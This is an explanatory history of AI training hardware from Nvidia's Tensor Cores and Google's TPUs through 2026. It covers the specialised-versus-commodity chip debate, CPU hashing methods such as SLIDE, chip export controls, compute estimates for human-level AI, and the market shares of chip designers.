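In May 2017 Nvidia announced the V100, a data-centre GPU with 640 matrix units that it called Tensor Cores. In each clock cycle, a Tensor Core did the 64 multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit floating-point numbers, and added the result to a third matrix. Together the Tensor Cores could do about 125 trillion operations a second, eight times as many as the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits. They could keep the running totals in 32 bits, which made them accurate enough for training as well as inference.

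These units were far smaller than the TPU's grid. Small blocks fit more matrices without waste. Google's 600-by-600 matrix, for example, divides into them exactly. But the chip has to move data in and out of the units more often. Nvidia also kept the V100's 64-bit circuits for scientific work, and the Summit supercomputer used more than 27,000 of the chips. Customers who wanted a processor for physics therefore helped pay for one that also suited neural networks.

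Google announced a second TPU in the same month, built for training as well as inference. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2020) present it as the natural next step after the first chip's success with inference.

### Why commodity chips came first

Google had the money to build a neural-network chip in 2006, but not enough work for the chip to do. By 2013, large networks trained on GPUs had proved useful, and Google could finally estimate how many chips its own services would need and whether that number would pass the break-even volume. Krizhevsky needed only two graphics cards from a shop, which he could buy without first convincing anyone that his project was worthwhile.

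Researchers had tried specialised chips much earlier without getting a similar breakthrough. From 1995 a speech-recognition project used 25 workstations called SPERT-II, each with a custom chip that made training 20 times as fast as on a standard workstation. That is comparable to the GPU's lead in 2009. But each chip could produce at most 640 million results a second, while one of the cards that trained AlexNet had a peak of about 1.6 trillion operations a second. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, so a single SPERT-II chip would have needed more than 20 years even at full speed. Being 20 times as fast as a 1995 CPU was not enough for the Toronto team, which needed the speed that graphics cards had reached after many generations funded by mass-market sales.

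The order of events supports a forecast of "commodity first" only if "commodity" means hardware that anyone can buy. Under Thompson and Spanuth's definition, GPUs were already specialised, so the breakthrough came on specialised chips. The same order also need not recur. In 2012, no company yet had a reason to build chips for neural network researchers. By the time AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, Google had already installed its TPUs for other purposes, and DeepMind could use them straight away.

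## 2018 to 2022: the dispute over specialised and commodity hardware

By 2018 most developers of large neural networks had moved away from CPUs. Engineers and researchers still disagreed about how much further specialisation could go, whether it was steering research towards one family of algorithms, and whether better software could make CPUs competitive again.

"Specialised" here refers to a chip's design and includes GPUs as well as TPUs, because most people in these disputes used the word that way. They usually used "commodity hardware" to mean CPUs, even though anyone could buy a GPU.

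### Slower general-purpose chips

Hennessy and Patterson (2019), two designers of general-purpose processors, made the best-known case for specialised hardware in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, the published version of a June 2018 lecture. They show that processors' annual speed gains on a standard set of integer programs had fallen from 52% to 23%, then 12%, and finally about 3%.

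For decades, smaller transistors had used proportionately less power, so designers could fit more on a chip without making it hotter. That relationship weakened sharply from 2007 and had almost gone by 2012. Other ways of making processors faster were also reaching their limits. A modern processor may have 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches, where the program can go either way. The processor predicts which way each branch will go and discards the work if the prediction is wrong. To waste less than 10% of its work, it has to predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, and few programs are that predictable. The benefit of adding cores is limited by the part of a program that must run in sequence. If that part is 1%, 64 cores make the program less than 40 times as fast but need nearly 64 times the power.

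By the catch-up formula, a tenfold lead lasts 78 years at 3% annual improvement, compared with 5.5 years at 52%. Hennessy and Patterson therefore recommended "domain-specific architectures", chips that handle one class of programs efficiently but remain programmable. They include GPUs in this category. Such chips save energy partly by using numbers with fewer bits and instructions that each do more work, as the first TPU did. They can also do without caches, which often consume about half of a CPU's energy, because a compiler can work out in advance what data a neural network will need. Languages such as TensorFlow help because they let programmers specify matrix multiplication explicitly, whereas a compiler would struggle to identify it in ordinary Python.

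For AI, 78 years is an overestimate, because the 3% figure measures how fast one program runs. Total output matters more in a data centre, and CPUs kept increasing it by adding cores and wider instructions.

Hennessy and Patterson themselves pointed out that rewriting software was another way to improve performance. A matrix multiplication written in Python ran almost 63,000 times as fast on the same Intel processor after programmers rewrote it in C, spread it over many cores, rearranged its data and used the chip's vector instructions. Hennessy and Patterson admitted that the example was extreme, but thought many programs could run 100 to 1,000 times as fast. Rewriting offered smaller gains for neural networks, because their developers already used carefully tuned libraries for matrix multiplication.

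Their history also includes a case in which sales volume beat a better design. In the 1980s, processors with simple instructions were about four times as fast as those with complex ones. Intel and AMD closed the gap with 500-person design teams and better factories. They were helped by the PC market, which bought about 350 million of their chips a year at its 2011 peak. But they did most of this while transistors were still improving quickly.

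### How much of the gain came from design

Specialised chips are also made of transistors, so their progress could slow for the same reason. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate the improvement that came from better transistors from the improvement that came from better design. They used data on 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip should be capable of, given its size, manufacturing process, clock speed and power. They then divided the improvement in real chips by the improvement the model predicted to get the designers' contribution.

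Bitcoin mining gave the clearest result. Miners run the same hash function repeatedly, which is an ideal job for a dedicated chip. Between late 2012 and 2016, mining chips' speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7.

| Application | Increase in speed | Part due to design | Further increase projected with 5-nanometre chips |
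|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on ASICs | 510-fold | 1.7-fold | 2- to 20-fold |
| Video decoding on ASICs | up to 64-fold | none in the fastest chips | 3- to 130-fold |
| Games on GPUs, over six years | 4- to 6-fold | 0.95- to 1.44-fold | 1.4- to 2.5-fold |
| Image-recognition networks on FPGAs | 9- to 24-fold | up to 6-fold | 2.1- to 3.4-fold |

Neural networks were a partial exception because engineers were still finding better ways to run them. The two expected those gains to level off as well, and the fastest FPGA designs already owed their lead to using more of the chip. They describe a paradox in a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects: an application suits a specialised chip if it is stable, parallel and well understood, but these properties also mean that the first good design leaves little to improve.

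Fuchs and Wentzlaff's study compares specialised chips mainly with their own predecessors, so it is weak evidence against switching from general-purpose chips to specialised ones. The best mining ASICs were about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as the baseline CPU. Improvement among the ASICs accounts for about 600-fold of that, which leaves a gain of roughly a thousandfold from changing the type of chip. They call this gain a non-recurring boost.

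A rough version of their method can be applied to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The H100 of 2022 had a peak rate for 16-bit matrix arithmetic 7.9 times that of the V100 of 2017. It had 3.8 times as many transistors and a clock about 1.2 times as fast, which together explain a factor of 4.5 and leave a factor of about 1.75 for design. Counting the H100's new 8-bit format doubles the design factor to 3.5, but this overstates the contribution of design because the H100 could also draw more than twice as much power. Most of the improvement in AI chips over these five years therefore came from more transistors and faster clocks, which were also available to commodity processors.

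### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker was more concerned with the research that specialised chips might prevent than with how long the chips would keep improving. A research idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a programmable mechanical computer. Babbage never completed it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough, and engineers had to rediscover several of its principles a century later. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but most of the field did not take these methods seriously until after 2010. Hooker blames the delay largely on CPUs, which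 were bad at large matrix multiplications, and partly on software, since AI students learned Lisp and the logic programming language Prolog. Hardware cannot be the whole explanation, because the CNAPS chip could train neural networks in the early 1990s and sold poorly.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts a similar change in machine translation. In 2005 Google showed a system based on counts of short phrases, trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. Academics feared they could never compete. By 2013 a university group with modest hardware had won a leading contest for translation into English because its program was much more efficient. Neural networks then replaced phrase-counting systems, a change the paper attributes to new hardware.

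Hooker feared that chips built for neural networks would make the next such change harder. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Designers therefore had good reason to build for algorithms that were already popular.

She used capsule networks to test this worry. An ordinary image-recognition network may detect two eyes and a mouth without checking that they are arranged like a face. In a capsule network, small groups of neurons also encode the position and orientation of each feature, and pass their results to the groups whose predictions agree. The Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard found in 2019 that such networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

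This shows that unusual ideas were hard to try, but not that a good one was lost. Nobody has shown that capsule networks would beat the alternatives at scale, and Hooker accepts that we can rarely know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Barham and Isard also blamed software, because libraries for these chips offered a few hand-tuned operations and ran anything else slowly. That problem has since eased. In 2021 OpenAI released Triton, a programming language that makes it much easier to write new operations for GPUs.

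A later case supports a milder version of her argument, in which GPUs influence the form of a new kind of network but do not stop researchers from exploring it. Transformers had replaced recurrent networks partly because they can process all the words of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU busy. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which carries a memory from word to word as recurrent networks do, and they wrote special GPU code to make it fast. The following year they restricted its mathematics so that most of the work became matrix multiplication, and its central layer ran two to eight times as fast.

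### If human-level AI needs a different algorithm

Hooker thought that the next breakthrough might need a fundamentally different combination of algorithm and hardware. She pointed to the brain, which runs on about as much power as an electric shaver, learns from far fewer labelled examples than a neural network, and adjusts its connections locally. She also argued that increasing the size of networks was improving them less and less. Nearly doubling the size of one image-recognition network had raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. Language models kept improving with size for years afterwards, so this second argument now looks weak. The brain is still evidence that another route exists, but not that developers must take it.

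If human-level AI does need a new algorithm, its developers would have to start with CPUs, FPGAs or whatever they could get to run on a GPU, because no chip would yet exist for it. A dedicated chip would follow two or three years after the algorithm had been shown to work.

But researchers would need a cheap way to show that the algorithm is useful. If it used a GPU only 1% as efficiently as a transformer does, an experiment that should cost $10,000 would cost $1 million, and few people would pay that for an unproven idea. The algorithm would then probably be delayed for a long time, as neural networks were, and the mainstream approach on mainstream chips might produce general-purpose AI first.

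SingularityNET, an AI company led by Ben Goertzel, chose to help develop the hardware it needed rather than wait for others to build it. Its Hyperon project stores knowledge as a graph of facts and the links between them, and reasons by following the links. The next fact can be anywhere in memory, so a processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and the work does not reduce to large matrix multiplications. Information Age's *AGI hardware in progress to speed up development of artificial general intelligence* reports that SingularityNET partnered with the chip company Simuli to make a chip for two standard graph searches, one that explores all the nearest links first and one that follows a single path as far as it goes. The partners planned to combine this chip with Simuli's Hypervector Chip, a chip for finding patterns in data, on an "AGI board".

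Goertzel said that methods his team had worked on for decades would finally show what they could do on the right hardware, but the announcement included no measurements to support this. The first Connection Machine had been a similar bet, and it found few buyers for its original purpose. The board does not appear to have reached the market. In 2024 SingularityNET announced a $53 million investment in computing centres with standard processors and GPUs from suppliers such as AMD and Nvidia.

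### Training on CPUs with hashing

Other researchers thought they could adapt neural networks to suit ordinary CPUs. For any input, many neurons produce zero or nearly zero, so most of the arithmetic has little effect on the answer. The difficulty is knowing which neurons to skip without computing them all. In 2019 Beidi Chen, Anshumali Shrivastava and colleagues at Rice University and Intel presented a solution, the Sub-LInear Deep learning Engine, or SLIDE.

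SLIDE uses locality-sensitive hashing, a technique for finding similar items quickly. It gives each neuron a short code based on its weights and files the neuron in a table under that code. The coding rule gives similar lists of numbers the same code more often than dissimilar ones. For each input, the program applies the same rule and looks up the neurons under the matching code. It computes only those neurons, treats the rest as zero, and then updates only the weights it used. Because training changes the weights, it has to refile the neurons from time to time.

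One such rule draws random planes through the space of possible weights and records which side of each plane a neuron falls on. If the angle between a neuron's weights and the input is θ degrees, a random plane leaves them on the same side with probability p = 1 − θ/180. With k planes per table and L separate tables, the program finds the neuron at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p^k)^L.

With 9 planes and 50 tables, the search almost always finds a neuron at 30 degrees from the input. The chance of finding one is 73% at 60 degrees and 9% at 90 degrees. For weights of similar length, a smaller angle means a stronger response, so the search mostly returns the neurons with the strongest responses.

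In the best-known test, a network was trained to recommend products from a catalogue of about 670,000 items on Amazon. SLIDE reached a given accuracy in about an hour on two Intel CPUs with 44 cores in total, while TensorFlow took 3.5 hours on a V100 GPU. Ordinary training on the CPUs took more than ten times as long as SLIDE, so the new algorithm had made up for the slower hardware.

The task suited the method unusually well. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and some 86 million of its 103 million weights were in the output layer, which had one neuron for each product. SLIDE computed about 3,000 of those output neurons per example, less than 0.5%. This reduced the multiplications in that layer more than 200-fold, but SLIDE was only 3.5 times as fast as the GPU. The GPU does arithmetic much faster and reads its data in order, while SLIDE reads from scattered locations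 in memory and has to maintain its tables.

Skipping neurons in the output layer would save proportionally less work in a large language model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, and the matrix linking its internal layers to a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would hold only 0.6 billion of them. Hashing would have to work in the other layers too, where the share of inactive neurons varies between designs. The best hashing rule also depends on the data. The two CPUs were no cheaper than the V100, so buyers would have saved time without saving money on the hardware.

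In 2021 the Rice group and Intel made SLIDE up to seven times as fast on the same hardware by using the CPU's wide vector instructions and, on newer chips, a 16-bit number format that Intel had added for neural networks. Some of the improvement on commodity hardware therefore came from circuits designed for AI.

### What became of SLIDE

Shrivastava co-founded ThirdAI to sell the approach. The company trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on CPUs, and in 2023 it announced a text generator with 2.5 billion. Leading developers kept training on GPUs and TPUs.

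The broader idea of computing only part of a network did spread, in forms that suit GPUs. Chen and Shrivastava worked on Deja Vu, a 2023 method that predicts which parts of a trained language model are needed for the next token. It roughly halved the time a 175-billion-parameter model took to produce text, but it ran on Nvidia GPUs and used small trained networks instead of hashing. Other developers divide a model's layers into large blocks, known as experts, and send each token to only a few of them. V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia GPUs, which handle the blocks well because each block is still a dense matrix.

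Defenders of specialised chips also pointed out that the 2019 result compared a sparse algorithm on a CPU with a dense one on a chip suited to dense arithmetic. They argued that a chip designed for the sparse algorithm might beat both.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. Some cryptocurrencies use algorithms designed to be hard to speed up with custom chips, for example by requiring a lot of memory, and the best ASICs for these manage only about a threefold gain. For decoding video, the gain can be in the thousands. SLIDE also depends on scattered memory lookups, which suggests a gain near the lower end of this range. However, SLIDE can process many examples independently, and engineers have since sped up comparable work. Google's engineers reported in 2023 that a unit for looking up entries in huge tables, which took up about 5% of the TPU chip, made some recommendation models run five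 to seven times as fast.

On this reasoning, developers would choose a CPU for human-level AI only if the algorithm needed so little computing that a CPU could run it, and they had no time to wait for a better chip. Laws restricting specialised chips could also lead developers to use CPUs.

### Rules that track AI chips

The dispute mattered to people who hoped to govern AI through its hardware. They argued that chips are physical objects, that a handful of companies make the best ones, and that officials can count them more easily than they can monitor software. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that AI chips could be up to a thousand times as efficient as CPUs, equivalent to about 20 years of progress at one doubling every two years. If the estimate is right, a country without AI chips can hardly compete. But controls on AI chips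 would miss anyone who trained on ordinary servers, which also have a large second-hand market, if a method like SLIDE worked for all neural networks.

The October 2022 US export controls on China illustrate the gap. They covered chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second and scored at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's A100 scored just under 5,000, while each of the CPUs in the SLIDE test would have scored about 54. But the rules also restricted supplies for supercomputers above a certain speed and density, whatever type of chip they used, so they would still have applied to a large enough CPU cluster.

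Large CPU machines were already capable of serious AI training. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which has no GPUs, sustained 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second on a standard test in 2020. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, which Fugaku could perform in about four days at that rate. A language model that needed 10^25 operations would occupy the whole machine for nearly nine months. Real training would run less efficiently than the test, and Fugaku cost about $1 billion. A government could train AI on CPUs if necessary, but it would struggle to do so in secret.

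### Whether a gaming PC could be enough

Rules based on large clusters would also fail if human-level AI needed very little computing. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run such a system at human speed. The estimate is for an AI as good at inventing science as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after researchers have generally learned how to make one. It therefore assumes a refined algorithm, and the first version could need far more computing.

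Byrnes uses the brain to set an upper limit on the computation required. It has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each transmits between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. At one operation per signal, that is at most 10^14 operations a second, the same figure Moravec had derived from the retina. An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes thinks the requirement may be much lower, because a program that uses the brain's methods need not simulate neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating a pocket calculator's circuits.

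His memory estimate is bolder. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. At that density, the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. The card can read that much from memory about 100 times a second, which he considers plenty for thinking at human speed.

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, estimated that around 1,000 GPUs would be needed, mainly for memory. He objected that compressing the brain's knowledge so heavily would increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and still seems to use less computation than the brain for comparable thoughts. Byrnes said his own conclusion was most likely to be wrong if researchers missed an efficient principle that the brain uses and made up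 for it with scale.

In June 2024 he raised his limit for the brain's stored information to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, but he kept his 75% estimate. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding 100 gigabytes would take five cards, or slower storage elsewhere in the PC. If each synapse has to count separately, which he considers possible but unlikely, the system would need 10 to 100 terabytes, or about 400 to 4,000 cards. The forecast depends much more on how much the system must store than on how fast it does arithmetic.

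The median estimate from forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 operations a second five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 times what the card can do. Their test of human parity was easier to pass than his, so the disagreement is even larger.

Byrnes also suspects that training could take little computation. A person needs about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so if an AI learned as efficiently, its training would take only 20 times as much computation as a year of its work. At 10^14 operations a second, that is about 6 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of what was used to train GPT-3. A thousand gaming cards could do it in just over a week if they could share the work perfectly. He cites an estimate that training a language model takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of its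 use. Nobody has found an algorithm that learns the way he describes, so regulators have no example to plan for.

His argument favours commodity hardware only in the sense of hardware that is widely available, because the RTX 4090 contains Nvidia's matrix units for neural networks. The US government's revised export rules of October 2023 also covered this gaming card, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

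## 2023 to 2026: the chips that train general-purpose models

Developers of the leading language models train them on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and some Chinese developers use Huawei's Ascend chips. All four are much narrower in design than a CPU, and outsiders can rent or buy all of them in some form. "Specialised" still refers to design and "commodity" to access, but both are matters of degree here, because a yes-or-no classification would put all four chips in the same category.

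### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI reported in 2020 that it had trained GPT-3 on V100s, Nvidia's first GPUs with matrix units. In 2023 it did not disclose the hardware behind GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It has since been more open, naming Nvidia's GB200 systems when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Google has named TPUs as the training hardware for each main version of Gemini from 1.0 to 3.

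Anthropic describes the hardware for its Claude models as a group, without specifying which chips it used for each model. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, the company says it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and chooses the hardware to suit the task.

| Model | Developer | Training chips | Chip designer | Access for outsiders | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
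| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | V100 GPUs | Nvidia | Buy or rent | Number of chips |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | Type and number |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | OpenAI | GB200 systems | Nvidia | Buy or rent | Number of chips |
| Claude family | Anthropic | TPUs, Trainium and GPUs | Google, Amazon and Nvidia | Rent all three, buy GPUs | Each chip's share of the training |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | Google | TPU v4 | Google | Rent | Number of chips |
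| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Google | TPUs | Google | Rent | TPU version and number |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | Colossus, a cluster of about 200,000 GPUs | Nvidia | Buy or rent | Mix of GPU types |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 2,048 H800 GPUs | Nvidia | Sold in China until October 2023 | None of these |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascend chips | Huawei | Buy or rent, mainly in China | Exact number |

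Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the H100's connections to other chips, so that it complied with the 2022 US export rules. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower connections partly by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to handle communication.

Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. Huawei reported that training used 30% of the peak arithmetic rate of its Ascend chips. The company sells the chips and measured this figure itself, but the model shows that a developer can train a system of this size without chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon.

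### How much computing capacity each company supplies

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how much computing capacity each chip designer ships. It measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

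Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the capacity between April and June 2026, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and Huawei 3.2%, according to the group's estimates quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a sponsored graphic that uses the same unit, gives Nvidia 65.5% for the last quarter of 2025, and its other figures put Google at about 22%.

That change is too small to prove a trend. Most companies do not publish their shipments, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, prices and press reports. Its 90% intervals typically run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. If every other figure were exact, Google's share would be 19% with its shipments at the low end of such a range and 34% at the high end. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

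The unit is rough because it is based on theoretical peak speeds and doesn't account for memory. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. The estimates also leave out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, though both companies produce far fewer than Google or Amazon.

Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1, and the total sold by the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

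### Why market share does not identify the training chips

The leading developers use only part of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The total of 6.1 million would be 38% of the H100-equivalents in operation, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at about 16 million. Much of the rest probably runs other companies' models, generates images or chooses which posts and adverts people see.

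Even the leading developers do not use most of their computing capacity for final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about equally between R&D and serving customers. In 2024, most of its R&D computing went to experiments.

The 2,048 GPUs in DeepSeek's training run amount to 0.01% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, so a chip with a negligible market share could still train a leading model. Trainium, with about a twentieth of new capacity, comes close to being an example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that it made up about half of Anthropic's fleet, by power, at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet was almost entirely Nvidia.

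Ownership of chips is an equally poor guide to whose models they are used for. Google has the world's largest stock of TPUs, but rents some of them to Anthropic, a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre xAI had built for Grok.

### How GPUs and TPUs converged

Nvidia started with a broad design and has devoted more and more of it to neural networks. The V100's matrix units worked on 16-bit floating-point numbers, and those of its successors could also handle 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers. The H100 then added 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the B200, which reached customers in late 2024, added 4-bit ones. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, far too few for most physics. In the B300 of 2025, Nvidia also removed most of the 64-bit circuits that scientists rely on, cutting the 64-bit rate from about 40 trillion operations a second to about 1.3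 trillion. It restored most of that speed in the next generation, Rubin, so the trend could still reverse.

Google started with a chip that only ran inference, then broadened the design to handle training and table lookups. Amazon built Trainium around a similar grid of multipliers but added small programmable cores for operations the grid cannot do. Programmers can use PyTorch, the most popular software for neural networks, on all three companies' chips.

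Specialised and commodity chips have also become more alike in how customers can get them. Google has rented out TPUs since 2018 and, according to Epoch AI, starts selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026. Amazon rents out Trainium alongside Nvidia's GPUs in its cloud service. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years and is installing an AI chip every 14 seconds. At that rate it would install about 4.5 million chips in two years, more than half of them not Nvidia GPUs but presumably mostly its own Trainium chips.

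The remaining differences can still affect how developers design a model. AMD's Helios connects 72 GPUs closely, while Google links up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in one system. The multiplier grids also differ in size. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that DeepSeek shaped its model's experts to fit Nvidia's H100 generation and that the resulting model runs poorly on TPUs. He also thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suit different hardware because OpenAI's activate a smaller part of the network for each token. These are milder cases of the hardware lottery, since the chips affected the details of the models but not whether anyone could build them.

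### Why Google and Amazon design their own

The prices in Epoch AI's data help explain why companies make their own chips even as the designs become more alike. The TPU prices are what Google pays its suppliers, while the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei prices are what customers pay. The last column divides each price by the chip's H100-equivalents.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Estimated price | Price per H100-equivalent |
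|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | $37,000 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.54 | $27,500 | $10,800 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2.33 | $11,700 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | $20,000 | $26,000 |

An Ironwood chip has 92% of a B300's peak speed, so it replaces about $39,700 worth of B300s and saves Google about $28,000. By the break-even formula, Google would recover a design cost of $725 million, the high estimate for a modern chip, after about 26,000 chips. It received about 51,000 between July and September 2025 alone, on the same estimates. The calculation assumes both chips reach the same share of their peak speed on real work and leaves out Google's spending on software. That spending would have to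 be several times the design cost to change the result.

Google makes this saving mainly by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, and little of it comes from a narrower design. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100-equivalent, which is half what Google pays for the same capacity in Ironwood chips. The comparison favours Nvidia because Google's price includes a profit for Broadcom, its design partner, but it suggests that GPUs are not expensive to build for the arithmetic they do.

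The price gap also explains why Nvidia looks more dominant by revenue than by computing capacity. Nvidia received 83% of the revenue from AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to a J.P. Morgan report described by Exame.

### Claude on several kinds of chip

Anthropic is the best evidence that a developer can use several types of chip. By April 2026 it was using, by its own count, more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, as well as TPUs and GPUs. It has also agreed to use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, with the first half due in early 2027.

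This shows that one company can develop a family of models across different chips. It is weaker evidence that a single training run can move between chips, because Anthropic could train one model on TPUs and the next on Trainium.

Supporting several chips costs money and causes faults. Much of the AI industry has built its programs on Nvidia's CUDA software. AMD offers a tool that translates some CUDA code, but says its own tools and Nvidia's are not directly interchangeable. Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, calls the move away from Nvidia slow and costly.

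Anthropic published an account of some of these faults in September 2025. A wrong setting on its TPU servers had made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in the software that translates programs for TPUs had also sometimes caused the most likely next token to be discarded, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. Both problems affected finished models. In training, a small numerical error could be harder to notice, because nobody knows exactly what a half-trained model should produce.

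AI may be making such moves faster. In the J.P. Morgan report, an unnamed leading laboratory claims that its own model helped cut the time needed to adapt its models to AMD's GPUs from 6 to 12 months to three days. Exame points out that the account has too little detail to apply to other companies. The claim also covers only getting models to run on the new chips, and training them there may take much more work.

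A large developer can justify the effort even without that help. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If cheaper chips saved 10% of that, the savings would pay 1,000 engineers $680,000 each. A start-up needs the savings more, but if it spent $5 million on computing, it would save only $500,000, which would not pay one engineer at that rate. It therefore has good reason to stay with Nvidia.

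### Whether GPUs have run out of easy gains

A specialised chip keeps its lead longer when GPUs improve slowly. Tim Dettmers (Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI) and Dan Fu (University of California, San Diego, and the cloud company Together AI) disagree about how much more GPUs can improve. They published opposing essays in December 2025 and debated them the next month in The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

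In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues from the physical limits of computation, mainly the time and energy a chip spends moving data from memory to its arithmetic circuits. He says that GPUs' performance for their price peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as matrix units, faster memory and 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8, or from 8 to 4, can double the speed, but 4-bit numbers have hardly any precision left to lose. He expects improvements in how racks of chips are organised to run out soon too. Because each further step in AI needs much more computing than the last, he concludes that progress will stall before AI can do everything people do, which for him includes physical work.

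Fu replies that developers waste most of the computing capacity they already have. According to *Research POV* (2025), a summary of the essay by his employer, Together AI, recent training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's used about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and models answering users in many cases use less than 10%. He also argues that existing models reveal little about current hardware, because their developers trained them on older chips. When he wrote, clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had barely begun to produce models. He thinks today's AI is already useful for difficult work such as writing fast GPU code under human guidance.

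DeepSeek's figures roughly confirm the 20%. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and each token uses 37 billion parameters, so 14.8 trillion tokens needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek spent 2.66 million GPU-hours on this, so the chips averaged 17% of their peak rate for 8-bit numbers, or 35% of their peak rate for 16-bit numbers. The 17% is the relevant figure because DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers.

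The same figures also support Dettmers's argument. When a chip's arithmetic becomes twice as fast but its memory and connections don't, utilisation falls because the arithmetic circuits spend more time idle. Some of the unused 80% may therefore be impossible to recover. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% would make training 2.5 times as fast, a large saving for anyone with a fixed budget. But the industry's total capacity grows by the same factor in about nine months, so better utilisation alone would not sustain progress for long.

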